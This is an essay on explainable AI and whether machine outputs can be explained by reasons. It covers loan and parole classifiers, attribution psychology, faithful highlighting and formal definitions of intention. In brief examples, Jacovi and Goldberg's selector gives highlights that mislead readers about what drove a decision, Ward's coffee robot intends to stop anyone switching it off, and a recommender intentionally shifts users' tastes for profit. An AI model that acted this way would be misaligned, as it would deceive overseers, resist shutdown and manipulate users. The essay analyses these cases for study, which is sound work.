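Baum and colleagues start from the question of who is responsible for a program's decisions. Suppose a company lets a program rank job applicants, and it puts a Black woman last because of her race and sex. Nobody at the company turned her down, and perhaps nobody there or at the developer could have foreseen that the program would. She has been wronged but has no one to blame. One remedy is to have the program recommend and a person decide. But people aren't to blame for what they couldn't have known, so the person needs an explanation of the recommendation. Baum and colleagues argue that an explanation by reasons is especially well suited to this, and their argument rests on cases where the person and the program disagree.

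A loan officer might read the woman's form and think she should get the loan, while the program recommends refusal. If the officer learns nothing more, she has to follow or overrule the recommendation by guessing whether the program detected something she missed.

Now suppose she learns that the recommendation depended on the low income figure. She knows from a telephone call that the applicant starts a better-paid job next month, which the form doesn't show, so she overrules the program for a reason she could defend to her manager. If the recommendation had depended on a missed payment that she had overlooked, she might have changed her own mind. If it had depended on the applicant's postcode, she could have ignored the recommendation and reported the fault. If she then decides badly, people can fairly blame her, because she knew what the recommendation depended on.

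This is a good argument for telling overseers which factor moved the output, but a weaker one for calling that factor the program's reason. With a true report of the factor and some knowledge of lending, the officer can work out for herself whether it favours refusal, so it makes no difference to her whether the program took it to do so. It would make a difference with a human colleague, because she could ask whether he had thought about the new job, and his answer might change her mind.

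The officer may also need more than an attribution. If the applicant paid off her debt yesterday, the officer can't tell from an attribution of half to income and half to debt whether the recommendation would now change. An officer who relied on that attribution and guessed wrong would have a fair excuse, and the applicant would again have no one to blame.

In *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, a talk at the Collège de France, Logins (2025) proposed improving explainable AI by moving from causal explanation to explanation by reasons. But Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, finds that the moral arguments for access to explanations often call for information about reasons, which is difficult and perhaps impossible to get from an automated system.

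### Graff's first horn: reasons as causes

Graff sorts theories of motivating reasons into two main families and argues that explainable AI fails on both.

In the first family of accounts, which includes Davidson's, a motivating reason is a state that causes an action or disposes the agent towards it. But a state can cause an action without being a reason for it, as Othello's jealousy does. A motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, in that the agent takes the consideration to count in favour of the act. Graff finds it unclear how any causal or dispositional state of a black-box model could ground that attitude.

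The debt charity that uses the lender's model to decide whom to offer free advice makes his doubt more concrete. If some state of the model amounted to counting low income in favour of refusing a loan, the same state would have to amount, at the charity, to counting it in favour of offering help. The model is the same in both offices, and the people who work there decided what an output of 1 is used for.

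Zerilli could answer that the system includes its function. He does say that people can predict the parole tool's output partly because they know its function is to assign risk scores to prisoners, much as they can't predict anything from an officer's beliefs about reoffending until they know that she sits on a parole board. This answer brings in an action, but only through the lender. If the lender's managers know that the program marks down low incomes, and approve of this because low earners default more often, then that consideration is a motivating reason for the managers. If training produced a penalty for certain postcodes and no one noticed, the postcode explains the refusals, but nobody acted on it.

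A better answer leaves out action and says that the model may take low income as evidence that someone will default, whatever people do with the output. The difficulty is explaining how this differs from mere sensitivity to income. Heat makes the mercury in a thermometer rise, but the mercury doesn't take heat as evidence of anything. A loan officer who takes low income as evidence of default has many connected dispositions. She will disregard the figure if she learns that it was a typing error, look harder at a retired applicant with a small pension and large savings, and object when a colleague ignores income altogether. A trained classifier is only disposed to give certain outputs for certain inputs, so if it treats the retired applicant differently, that is because the savings were another input.

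Zerilli suggests that if a strong input points to one category and another input "tries and fails" to override it, the network wants to assign that category in something closer to the way a thermostat wants a certain temperature. But a program that adds 5 and subtracts 2 also ends up above zero, and it would be odd to say that the 2 had tried to prevent this. A thermostat also keeps acting until the room returns to the set temperature, whereas a classifier calculates once and stops. If someone alters the input, the classifier calculates a different answer and does nothing to restore the old one.

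None of this proves that a machine could never take something as a reason. Some philosophers would say that when a person takes something as a reason, this is just a large bundle of dispositions. If so, a machine with enough of the same dispositions might do it too. Graff's objection is strong against loan and parole classifiers because they have so few of these dispositions.

### Graff's second horn: reasons as a favourable light

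According to the other family of theories, a reason explanation is an interpretation that shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective, as "he spoke up out of love of truth" does in Anscombe's example. Graff concludes that whoever gives such an explanation must be able to accurately answer normative why-questions about the decision-maker, and that the decision-maker must have concerns and beliefs that other people can recognise.

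A loan officer who holds a low income against an applicant can explain that people on low incomes miss more payments. If asked why that matters, she can say that the firm has to get its money back. Both answers show why refusing the loan seemed worthwhile to her. Someone with a SHAP printout can explain why low income counted against the applicant only by giving the size of its contribution, the baseline, or the pattern in past loans that led the training program to that weight. These are causes, the kind of answer that Anscombe excluded from her question "Why?"

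Zerilli's own discussion of pneumonia shows the problem with filling the gap with the learned pattern and the goal, by saying that the model "believes" that low earners default and "wants" to predict defaults. A system may find that patients with asthma recover from pneumonia more often, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. Suppose two doctors also regard asthma as a good sign, one because of a mistaken belief that it strengthens the lungs and the other because of the extra treatment. Since their reasons differ, only the second would start to worry about asthmatic patients if the hospital stopped giving that treatment. The classifier's correlation is consistent with both doctors' views, so someone who explains the classifier by attributing either view to it has made that view up.

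The trivial desire is a problem here too, because saying that a classifier wanted to assign a score adds nothing to the fact that it assigned one. If we learn that an officer wanted to protect the firm's money, by contrast, we learn something about how she saw refusal.

Zerilli's strongest reply is that his argument doesn't need explanations to show a decision in a favourable light. He set out to show that a short, predictive explanation lets people assess a decision, and Graff's dilemma doesn't refute that. Baum and colleagues could reply similarly. They could add that engineers might build a program around considerations that people chose for their bearing on the decision, such as steady work and past repayments, with a known rule leading from each to the recommendation. Normative why-questions about such a program would have accurate answers, and those answers would be about the people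 who chose the considerations, which is probably what an overseer wants.

So for classifiers, Graff has the stronger argument about whose reasons these are. He recommends treating the output of explainable AI as causal explanation, and warns that talk of reasons creates false expectations and may lead people to rely too much on a system.

### Having to live up to a reason

Zerilli's second premise allows for differences between people and machines, and Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, proposes one. Several researchers have argued that human decisions are as opaque as a computer's, so simple explanations should be enough for both. Peters replies that people who explain their decisions often then regulate their thoughts and actions to fit the explanation. This does not happen when a program generates an explanation of a classifier.

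Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant and cites his debts. The next applicant has the same income and no debts. The officer now has some motive to approve her, since her colleagues heard her explanation and she wants to see herself as consistent. Even if debt had little to do with the first refusal, it may well affect the second decision, so her explanation may become a fair guide to what she does next. If a model had refused the first applicant and SHAP had attributed the refusal to debt, the model would treat the next applicant exactly as it would have if nobody had run SHAP.

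A fixed model needs no such pressure to be consistent, because it always gives the same output for the same form. This is an advantage over a tired officer. But the model is consistent with its own rule, and the customer has only the explanation, which may describe that rule badly. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* also warns that such explanations could mislead people by prompting an expectation that is usually warranted when a person gives reasons.

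Peters claims only that people frequently regulate themselves in this way, and that their decisions are sometimes more transparent as a result. An official who never sees the same kind of case twice, or whose explanations nobody remembers, may feel little pressure to live up to the reasons they give. An institution can supply the pressure that a program lacks. If a lender publishes its grounds for refusing loans, checks its model against them every month and retrains the model when the two diverge, its customers can rely on those grounds much as they rely on an officer's word, though the lender, rather than the model, is living up to them.

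### The charge of rationalisation

Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, make the harsher charge that methods such as LIME produce rationalisations. They illustrate it with an imaginary law school that admits students by their college grades and score on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They made up data for 150 students and fitted two models. A straight-line formula misclassified nine students, and a small neural network, which could fit a curved boundary between admission and rejection, misclassified six.

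Unlike the formula, the network needs a separate explanation. Babic and Cohen draw a straight line that touches the curve near the middle of the data, around an LSAT score of 165 and a grade average of 3.6. The line and the curve almost coincide there but separate further out. According to the line, a student with an LSAT score of 175 needs a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. A rejected student who relied on the line could spend a year raising her average to 3.1 and be rejected again.

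Babic and Cohen acknowledge that LIME would normally fit a new line for that student, but they think this makes matters worse. They give the example of a man whose date says that she likes him but never goes out with men under six feet. A month later he finds out that she is seeing someone who is 5 feet 8. Her explanation fitted his case, but it can't have been her real reason. They argue that a method that gives different formulas to different applicants is similarly "insincere-by-design". They add that they don't mean to treat the algorithm as a person.

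The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. The woman stated a general rule about height and then broke it. If she had said that his height put her off on top of everything else, her shorter boyfriend would not be evidence against her. A network with a curved decision boundary can reject one student mainly for her grades and another mainly for her test score, and an honest admissions office should then give them different explanations. Either explanation would be misleading only if it were presented as the school's policy. LIME also differs from a person making excuses because it gets its weights by running the model on altered cases.

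The objection still counts against treating a LIME formula as the model's reason, because the network never applied that formula to anyone. It also counts against the beliefs Zerilli attributes to a system on the basis of local explanations. He concedes in a footnote that these may contradict the system's other beliefs. Suppose someone said of one student that grades matter most, and of the next that they hardly matter. She would have to explain the difference, and if she couldn't, her listeners would doubt that she held either view.

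### Justification in place of explanation

In a later paper with Savulescu, *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Babic and Cohen give up on explaining black-box models and ask for justification instead. They argue that explanations need motivating reasons, which methods like LIME and SHAP are meant to supply but can't. Justifications need only normative reasons, which people can supply themselves by moral argument. On their view, a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can readily understand it.

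They point to American appeals courts. An appeals judge asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound. She doesn't ask whether, say, a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor was really moved by sympathy for the police. Similarly, doctors and patients trust paracetamol because of long use and the institutions that test drugs, although researchers still don't fully know how it works.

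Babic and colleagues' main example is Tom, who is waiting for a kidney. An algorithm has put him 57th in a queue of 100, and he wants to know why. They say that a LIME or SHAP explanation would give him neither the motivating reason he was promised nor a good normative one, because fitting an approximation to a model is a technical process that doesn't reliably track moral considerations. They think he should instead be told whether his place is defensible, given how badly he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, how long he would live with it, and principles such as not counting race. They then suppose that the first fifty patients are all White, in their fifties and in poor health, while the last fifty are all Black, in their twenties and in good health. Tom is Black, and they find it hard to see how his place could be justified.

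In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) is more optimistic about the tools. Writing about science, he argues that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons for the outputs of opaque systems, and that some uncertainty about what produced an output is tolerable because even research done entirely by humans carries a risk of error. This is compatible with his earlier paper, since an explanation can give people something worth weighing even though the system will never regulate itself by it.

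But Tom's complaint is partly about how he got his place, which moral argument about the queue can't settle. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent organ algorithm that is fair except that it marks patients down for driving a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding an algorithm needn't lead to trust, but it also shows that somebody had to know what the algorithm used in order to distrust it. Few patients drive red sports cars, so a review of who received kidneys might well have found nothing wrong. The appeals court has a similar limit, since Babic and colleagues accept in a footnote that evidence of a bribe would matter to the appeal however sound the written opinion was.

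Their influenza example depends even more plainly on causes. A hospital treats the sickest patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to be refused treatment. The policy may still be defensible if the White patients really are sicker, but it may well not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness more often in Black patients. The principle and the outcome are the same in both cases, so the hospital has to find out how the measure works and where it goes wrong to tell which case it is in.

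## How people turn partial explanations into motives

Graff's warning that talk of reasons creates false expectations is partly a claim about psychology. A customer who learns that her low income moved her score may conclude that the bank's program distrusts poor people, although the number she received has nothing to do with trust. Long before anyone had to explain a computer's decisions, psychologists found that people draw conclusions like this from very little information.

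### Two triangles and a disc

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They made the film by photographing cardboard shapes and moving them slightly between exposures.

Three groups of undergraduate women each watched the film twice. The 34 women in the first group were asked only to write down what happened. One described almost everything as geometry, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

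The 36 women in the second group were told to treat the shapes as people, and then answered ten questions. Thirty-five of them described the large triangle as aggressive or something close to it, and 33 thought the disc went into the "house" because it was afraid or wanted protection. They agreed much less about why the triangles fought. Eighteen saw two men fighting over a woman, 11 attributed the fight to the large triangle's bullying character, and one saw an angry mother punishing two children for coming home late. Everyone saw a fight in the movements, but the women had to supply the motive themselves, and they supplied different ones.

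Some of the agreement came from the questions. "Why did the two triangles fight?" implies that they fought for a reason, so the first group's answers are better evidence of what people do unprompted. Heider and Simmel had also planned scenes in which one shape chases another, so viewers who saw a chase had understood the film correctly. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a repeat of the experiment 75 years later, used 32 new videos, each also designed to depict a social plot.

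Anyone who took the story literally mistakenly attributed the two psychologists' plan to the triangle. Similarly, a customer who senses an aim behind the decision to refuse her may be right, and her only mistake may be attributing the lender's aim to the program.

### When people look for a reason

Knobe and Malle distinguish explanations that give someone's reasons from explanations that cite causes, such as a stable trait. In Malle's wider theory, which kind people give depends on whether they think the behaviour was intentional. If they do, they usually cite what the agent wanted or believed, as in "he took the early train to avoid the crowd". They may also mention something that lay behind those reasons, such as his upbringing, or something that let him succeed, such as an empty platform. If they think the behaviour was unintentional, they give only causes, as in "he slipped because the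 step was wet".

In *F. EX*, his scheme for classifying everyday explanations, Malle tells researchers to go by how the explainer saw the behaviour. By that rule, a customer who says that the program refused her in order to protect the bank has given a reason explanation, regardless of what happens inside the program.

How people already see a program often determines whether they read a motive into an explanation of its decision. "Because her income was low" can state a cause or a reason, and the wording doesn't show which. A customer who already thinks the program refused her on purpose will take it as a reason, while an engineer looking for a fault in the same program will take it as a cause.

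Disapproval can influence that early judgement. Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who approves a new programme to increase profit. The chairman has been told that it will also harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about that. When asked, 82 per cent of people said he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story, except that the programme would help the environment, and only 23 per cent said he helped it intentionally. The chairman was equally indifferent in both stories. If the result carries over to software, people will be more likely to see intent when a loan program penalises a poor neighbourhood than when it favours one. It may not carry over fully, because the chairman knew what would happen and a loan program may not.

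### A faithful explanation of a film review

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) applies this psychology to programs that classify text. It divides the explanation of a decision into two parts. Causal attribution identifies the chain of causes that led to the decision. In social attribution, the observer assigns beliefs, goals or intent to whatever produced that chain. A faithful explanation gets the causes right but doesn't control which beliefs, goals or intent the observer assigns.

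One example is a design with two components. A selector picks out some words in a text and hides the rest, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers have counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor had no other input. Readers are likely to see the words either as a summary the program made before reaching a decision or as evidence it gathered to support a decision it had already reached, but the design doesn't guarantee that they are either one.

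Jacovi and Goldberg imagine this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A program wrongly classifies it as negative and highlights "disappointed". A reader will probably think the program innocently mistook a complaint about the length for a complaint about the film.

In their example, though, the classification depended on the word "Iran". The selector had learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, and if the film had been about Hawaii, the program would have classified the review as positive. But the developers had also trained the selector to copy the highlights that people choose, and people avoid giving a country's name as grounds for a bad review. The selector therefore passed on "disappointed", but only when "Iran" had already determined that the review would be classified as negative. The predictor learned that "disappointed"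 was a very reliable sign of a negative review when it came from this selector. The highlight is still faithful in the accepted sense, since the predictor received only the highlighted text.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe this as an "inherent incentive of the model to lie and pretend". That goes too far, and it is the kind of unwarranted attribution of intent that their paper is about. Training favoured a selector that led to the right labels and also produced human-looking highlights, and highlighting "disappointed" did both. That is a problem in itself, but nothing in the example requires the selector to have any aim of keeping the truth from a reader.

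The review is invented, so Jacovi and Goldberg also tested whether real highlights could carry information in ways that readers wouldn't expect. They took highlights from trained systems, removed the words, and kept only the positions in the text that the selector had chosen. Then they trained another program to guess the system's decision from those positions. On film reviews from IMDB, where chance is 50 per cent, the program was right 69 per cent of the time for one system and 54 per cent for another. On news articles in four categories, it was right between 35 and 42 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. But on one set of texts with three possible labels, it did barely better than chance for one system (33.45 per cent against 33.33).

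They also guessed the system's decision from the number of commas, dashes, capital letters and so on in the highlighted words. For one system's decisions about news articles, these guesses were right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent when they counted the same things in the full text.

As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, these results don't prove that any predictor used the pattern. The pattern could have a harmless explanation. For instance, people who dislike a film may tend to put their verdict in a different part of the review. But the results undermine the assumption that a highlight can only work through what its words mean.

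### Deciding first and highlighting afterwards

Their remedy, predict-select-verify, has the predictor read the whole text and decide first. The selector then picks some words, and the program checks that the predictor makes the same decision from those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, because it runs afterwards. This method also avoids the loss of accuracy from hiding most of the text, which raised the error rate on IMDB reviews by 13 to 22 per cent in the systems they compared.

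A reader who takes these highlights as evidence for a decision will be right, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the highlights include everything that influenced it. Suppose a program of this kind classifies the review about Iran as negative because of the word "Iran". The selector picks "disappointed", the predictor classifies that one word as negative, and the check succeeds. The reader sees the same highlight as before and is likely to draw the same wrong conclusion. "Disappointed" was enough for a negative decision, but "Iran" made the difference in this one.

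Jacovi and Goldberg's further proposal works better. The user names the decision she expected and some words that she thinks support it, and the program looks for the shortest addition to those words that brings back the actual decision. An automatic version starts from the longest part of the text that would have led to the other decision. They tried it on a business story about faulty Siemens mobile phones, which a model had classified as science and technology. The model classified the story correctly when the headline was removed, but adding back "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to make it go wrong again.

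The automatic version would probably find the missing word in the film review. If the program classifies the review as positive with only "Iran" removed, then "Iran" is the missing word. This method runs the model again, and it works for the same reason as running the loan program without the woman's debt.

A reader who learns that the word "Iran" made a program classify a film review as negative may decide that the program is prejudiced against Iranians. The program may have learned the association because the films about Iran in its training data were mostly grim war films that reviewers disliked, or because the reviewers themselves were prejudiced. The highlight shows which word affected the classification, but the reader has to infer why.

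### The parts that readers fill in

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, draw on psychology to list the parts of a full explanation of behaviour. They illustrate them with a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. Dirt covered its camera, so its software misread a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign. The car was travelling at 50 when it hit a bump that it couldn't detect, lost its steering and left the road. Someone who thinks of the software as the driver could divide this account into four parts:

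- **Internal representation** is how the system takes the world to be. The software registered a limit of 50 km/h, along with a rule to drive at or below the limit.
- **Causes of the representation** are the things in the world that produced it, here the real sign, the camera and the dirt. With a clean camera the software would have registered 20.
- **External causes** affect the outcome without affecting the representation. The software would have misread the sign with or without the bump, but without the bump there would have been no crash.
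- **Contrast cases** are the alternatives with which the explanation compares the event. One might be the same drive with a clean camera, or last week's drive along the same road at 20 km/h.

Someone who heard only that the car was doing 50 in a 20 zone might well say that it was in a hurry, but nobody who had the whole account would need to give it a motive.

Jacovi and colleagues then go through the common methods of explaining AI systems and find that each one leaves out at least one part. External causes are missing throughout, since these methods deal only with the software. The other gaps differ:

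| Explanation | What it supplies | What readers have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| A training example that influenced the output | A cause, and a comparison with training that lacked the example | What the model took from the example |
| Feature attribution | The parts of the input that mattered | What those parts stood for in the model, and often the comparison |
| Concept attribution, which looks for ideas such as "whiskers" in a model's internal state | A representation | What caused it, and often the comparison |
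| A written rationale, from a model trained on human explanations | A representation in words | What caused it, and the comparison |

The guesses people make from partial explanations can easily be wrong. Suppose a program classifies the restaurant review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive, and an attribution shows that "Mexican" contributed. One reader may imagine "Indian" in its place and conclude that the program has a view about countries, while another may imagine "fish" and conclude that it has a view about kinds of food. Or suppose a program classifies a photograph of a cat as showing a carnivore, and a concept attribution finds "whiskers" in the model's internal state. People will assume that the program detected the cat's whiskers, but it may have mistaken blades of long grass for them.

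The woman who applied for a loan is in the same position. If her letter attributes half of the refusal to her low income, it gives a cause but not a motive. She may fill the gap with "they think poor people are careless" or "they think I'd struggle to repay", which are very different things to believe about a bank. She may also fill it with something the bank wants, because an internal representation can include wants as well as beliefs. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a man who robs a bank because he needs money.

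For Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation succeeds if the reader's understanding of the system remains consistent with further observations. They consider faithfulness helpful for this but not required, and they recommend letting people question the system until the contradictions are gone. This works in the cat example, because a reader who thinks the program relies on whiskers will be surprised when it classifies a photograph of a tortoise in long grass as a carnivore, and can correct her understanding. Beliefs about motives are much harder to contradict. If the woman thinks the program looks down on poor people, another refusal will fit her view. It will fit equally well if she thinks the program is protecting the bank's money, so both views are coherent in this sense even though both may be false.

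Training in AI doesn't seem to remove the habit. Jacovi and colleagues report that Upol Ehsan and others compared students of AI with people without that background. Both groups attributed humanlike mental abilities to a system after reading explanations of its behaviour. They did so more when the explanations were in ordinary language, and less when the explanations didn't justify what the system had done.

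### From numbers to a story

Ordinary language makes it easy to tell a story, and a story adds things that a list of causes lacks, such as order. Heider and Simmel showed their third group, of 44 women, the same film backwards, which changed only the sequence of the shapes' positions. All but two again saw human actions, but the stories varied far more. In one, an executioner comes to kill a prisoner, who gets away. In another, a husband and wife quarrel over their child. A third has Man, Woman, Evil and Fate as its characters.

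People telling a story also choose which events to include and where to end. The forward film ends with the large triangle smashing the house, and 34 of the 36 women in the second group attributed this to rage at the other two shapes' escape. In their story, the escape explains the smashing, and the smashing confirms that the triangle was a bully all along. The philosopher J. David Velleman argued in "Narrative Explanation" (2003) that a story leads its audience through a familiar sequence of feelings to a resolution, and that people can mistake their sense of resolution for an understanding of why the events happened.

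SHAP values have no sequence, because the method averages over every possible order of the features. Yet systems such as XAIstories and Explingo use a language model to turn SHAP values into a readable paragraph. This is attractive because many customers can't make sense of a bar chart of contributions. But the paragraph also contains material that isn't in the SHAP values, which raises the question of where it comes from.

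The woman's attributions were 0.5 for low income and 0.5 for high debt. A language model could easily turn this into: "Because her income was low, she had come to rely on credit, and together these made the bank doubt that she could repay." Most of this isn't in the numbers, though it reads well and mentions both features. The numbers don't show that her low income led to her debt, which might date from a divorce. "Together" suggests that the bank refuses only people with both problems, but the numbers would be the same if it refused anyone with either. "Doubt" implies that the bank had an opinion about her, though perhaps nobody there had looked at her form.

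Someone checking the paragraph against the SHAP values would find no mistake in the features or their relative size. The model adds meaning through the connecting words "because", "come to rely", "together" and "doubt", which that check doesn't cover. A developer could forbid the model to use these words, but the paragraph would then become a list again.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, suggest why such prose is persuasive. They coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind language that resembles human communication, much as people see faces in clouds. They add that grammar may strengthen the effect, since a verb like "say" leads readers to expect a speaker who means something. Similarly, writing that the program "considered" her debt makes it sound as though the program thought about it. Freire and colleagues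 note that such impressions aren't always mistaken, but their strength is a poor guide to whether they are right.

It would be better to let the lender fill the gaps in the paragraph. The people who run the lender know why they care about income, whereas a language model working from two numbers would be guessing. They could write, "we lend less to people on low incomes because they miss more payments". If that is true, it gives the customer a real reason and makes clear that the reason is the lender's.

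### Explaining what a car did

A loan program is an easy case because little of what it does looks purposeful. A self-driving car, by contrast, moves through traffic towards a destination. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) examined how people explain what such a car does. They made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, each with one blue car. In one, the car slows down for a corner that hides a crossing, then stops for two pedestrians.

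In the first study, 54 people watched seven animations each and answered four questions about the blue car in their own words. One question asked only for a description. The others asked why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, how the situation influenced it, and what changes to the situation would have made it act differently. Half the participants read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only about a "car". In the second study, 382 other people rated 986 of the answers, excluding the descriptions, on how far each one concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, and on how satisfying, complete and detailed it was.

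Gyevnar and colleagues' raters preferred answers about the car's purposes to answers about what might have changed its behaviour. They liked answers about how the situation influenced the car about as much. The estimated advantage over the what-if answers was 0.09 for purposes and 0.10 for the situation. The ratings of content gave a stronger result for purposes, because the more an answer seemed to be about the car's goals, the better people thought it was, whatever question it responded to. This predicted their judgements better than any other feature measured. However, the same person gave both ratings, and someone who likes an explanation may rate it higher on everything.

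Participants also mentioned purposes without being asked for them. Of 361 plain descriptions, 138 (38 per cent) contained phrases such as "wait to" or "to let", as in "waited at the crossing for pedestrians to cross". This is weaker evidence that people habitually attribute purposes unprompted than the responses of Heider and Simmel's first group, because the researchers had told participants the car's destination at the start.

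Gyevnar and colleagues found no sign that it mattered whether the writers thought the car was self-driving. They conclude that people don't hesitate to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to autonomous vehicles, though they allow that this may just be a convenient way to talk. But raters judged how satisfying, complete and detailed an explanation was by answering questions that always called the car self-driving, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have judged the same explanation differently for a human driver. No self-driving software controlled the cars in the animations. As with the triangles, any purpose in the blue car's movements came from the researchers, so the ratings couldn't show whether an explanation was faithful to a real system.

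### Whether purposes help people predict

There is a good argument that purposes are still useful in explanations. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that a goal is a robust cause, one that would have produced the same result in different circumstances. If a woman intends to drive home and finds her usual road closed, she gets home by another road. Someone who knew her goal could predict where she would end up, which someone who knew only her usual route could not do. Heider thought that this persistence distinguished intentional action from physical causation. For example, Romeo would climb a wall to reach Juliet, whereas iron filings drawn towards a magnet stop at a piece of card placed in between.

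The argument is convincing for a system that finds another way when its first is blocked. If a self-driving car plans a new route whenever a road is closed, "it's heading for the station" is a short and accurate guide to what it will do, and a list of steering commands couldn't replace it. But passengers may also need to know what the software has detected. If they know only that the car is trying to obey the speed limit, they will expect it to drive at 20 km/h after a 20 km/h sign, and they will be wrong if its camera is too dirty to pick up the sign.

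Gyevnar and colleagues didn't test whether explanations by purpose improve prediction, and they leave the question open. But in the earlier experiments they review, people predicted a simple system's decisions better after reading what change would have reversed a decision, for example that someone over the legal alcohol limit would have been under it after only three drinks.

They also warn that a company could shift responsibility by attributing purposes to its AI system. After an accident, saying "the car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" draws attention away from the people who designed the car. For credit decisions, they suggest that customers may be entitled to an explanation in terms of the bank's financial goals, which correctly attributes the purpose to the bank.

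Assuming that the loan program wants to avoid bad loans would make people's predictions worse. Suppose a woman who was refused a loan will start a better-paid job next month. A loan officer who wants to avoid bad loans will change her decision when she hears about the job. People who think the program has the same aim will expect it to approve the loan too, but it will refuse the woman again because the form has no box for a future job.

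## Definitions of intention that can be tested on a machine

People who expect the loan program to change its decision when the woman gets a better job assume it has the same aim as the loan officer. The most direct way to check would be to look for that aim inside the program, which is easy for one family of programs.

### Programs that store their intentions

Engineers who write belief-desire-intention programs borrow from Bratman's account of intention. They give the software a store of beliefs about its surroundings, a list of things it could aim for, and a separate list of aims it has adopted. A hospital delivery robot of this kind might work as follows:

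1. It updates its beliefs from its sensors: the blood samples are on ward 3, and the lift is out of order.
2. It picks an aim that it can achieve, "take the samples to the laboratory", and adds it to its list of intentions.
3. It looks up a plan for that intention and carries out the next step, which today means using the ramp.
4. It keeps the intention until the samples arrive or it registers that they can't, and it turns down jobs that would get in the way.

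A decision trace from this robot can print its stored intention. To test whether that intention guides the robot, an engineer can delete it from storage and see whether the robot stops heading for the laboratory. If the robot keeps going, the printed line was a record that did not guide its actions, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example.

This method shows which intention the robot has, but it assumes that the stored item is an intention. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that such frameworks usually leave intention undefined. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque did define it in formal logic in 1990. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018) summarize their definition in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it has a plan that it justifiably believes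 will produce the outcome, and it did not intend the opposite before it began. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that this logic can't represent how much an agent values an outcome or what would have happened if it had acted differently.

A recommender, a program that chooses what to show people next, usually has no stored list of intentions. Training sets a huge quantity of numbers inside it, none of them labelled as an aim. A trace records which videos it showed and to whom, but no intentions. So a definition of intention that applies to recommenders has to rely on something else, such as what the system would have done in different circumstances.

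### If the outcome were guaranteed

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't need the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect.

Ward and colleagues use this reasoning to define intention. An agent intended an outcome of its act if guaranteeing that outcome would have made some other act just as good for the agent. The definition also covers steps toward a goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, and to stop anyone from switching it off first, because it would skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed.

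The full definition is longer, partly because people can have several reasons for one act. Alice gives to charity to help others, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and none of these reasons would be enough by itself. If she were going to look good anyway, she might still give for the other two reasons. The definition therefore allows several outcomes to be guaranteed together, but it uses the smallest set for which guaranteeing them makes another act as good. Otherwise, Alice would also count as intending to receive the charity's newsletter.

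The definition also has to account for luck. Suppose a spy sends signals to lead submarines into a minefield. If a signal fails to arrive and a submarine happens to steer into the mines anyway, the spy wanted this but did not intentionally cause it. The definition therefore guarantees an outcome only in circumstances where the agent's act made a difference.

In the formal version, π is the agent's policy, meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, and π̂ is an alternative policy that it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome belongs to a set *Y* for which

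$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Bigl[\sum U\Bigr] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Bigl[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Bigr]$$

and no smaller set would do. *U* stands for utility, a number for how much the agent values a result, and 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if the outcomes in *Y* still turned out, in the circumstances *W*, as they would have under its own policy. *W* has to include the actual circumstances and must also be as small as possible.

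Both sides use the agent's own beliefs about the world, so an agent can't intend an effect that it didn't know its action could have. Ward and colleagues stress that they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, not its intentions for the future. Their definition therefore captures the purpose of an act, but not the commitment that Bratman describes.

### A recommender that changes people's tastes

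Suppose a recommender can show a user video A or video B, and its utility is the money it earns. Only A would shift the user's tastes. The recommender shows A.

In the first case, A earns 5 now and another 4 later by shifting tastes, for a total of 9, while B would earn 6. If the shift were guaranteed whichever video the recommender showed, B would also get the extra 4, for a total of 10 against A's 9. The recommender would then have shown B, so on this definition it intended the shift.

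In the second case, A earns 8 now, B would earn 6, and the shift earns nothing. A would still win by 8 to 6 if the shift were guaranteed, so the shift was a side effect. The recommender intended to earn the immediate 8, because if it were going to earn 8 now anyway, B would be just as good.

A third case combines the two. A earns 8 now, B would earn 6, and the shift earns 4 later.

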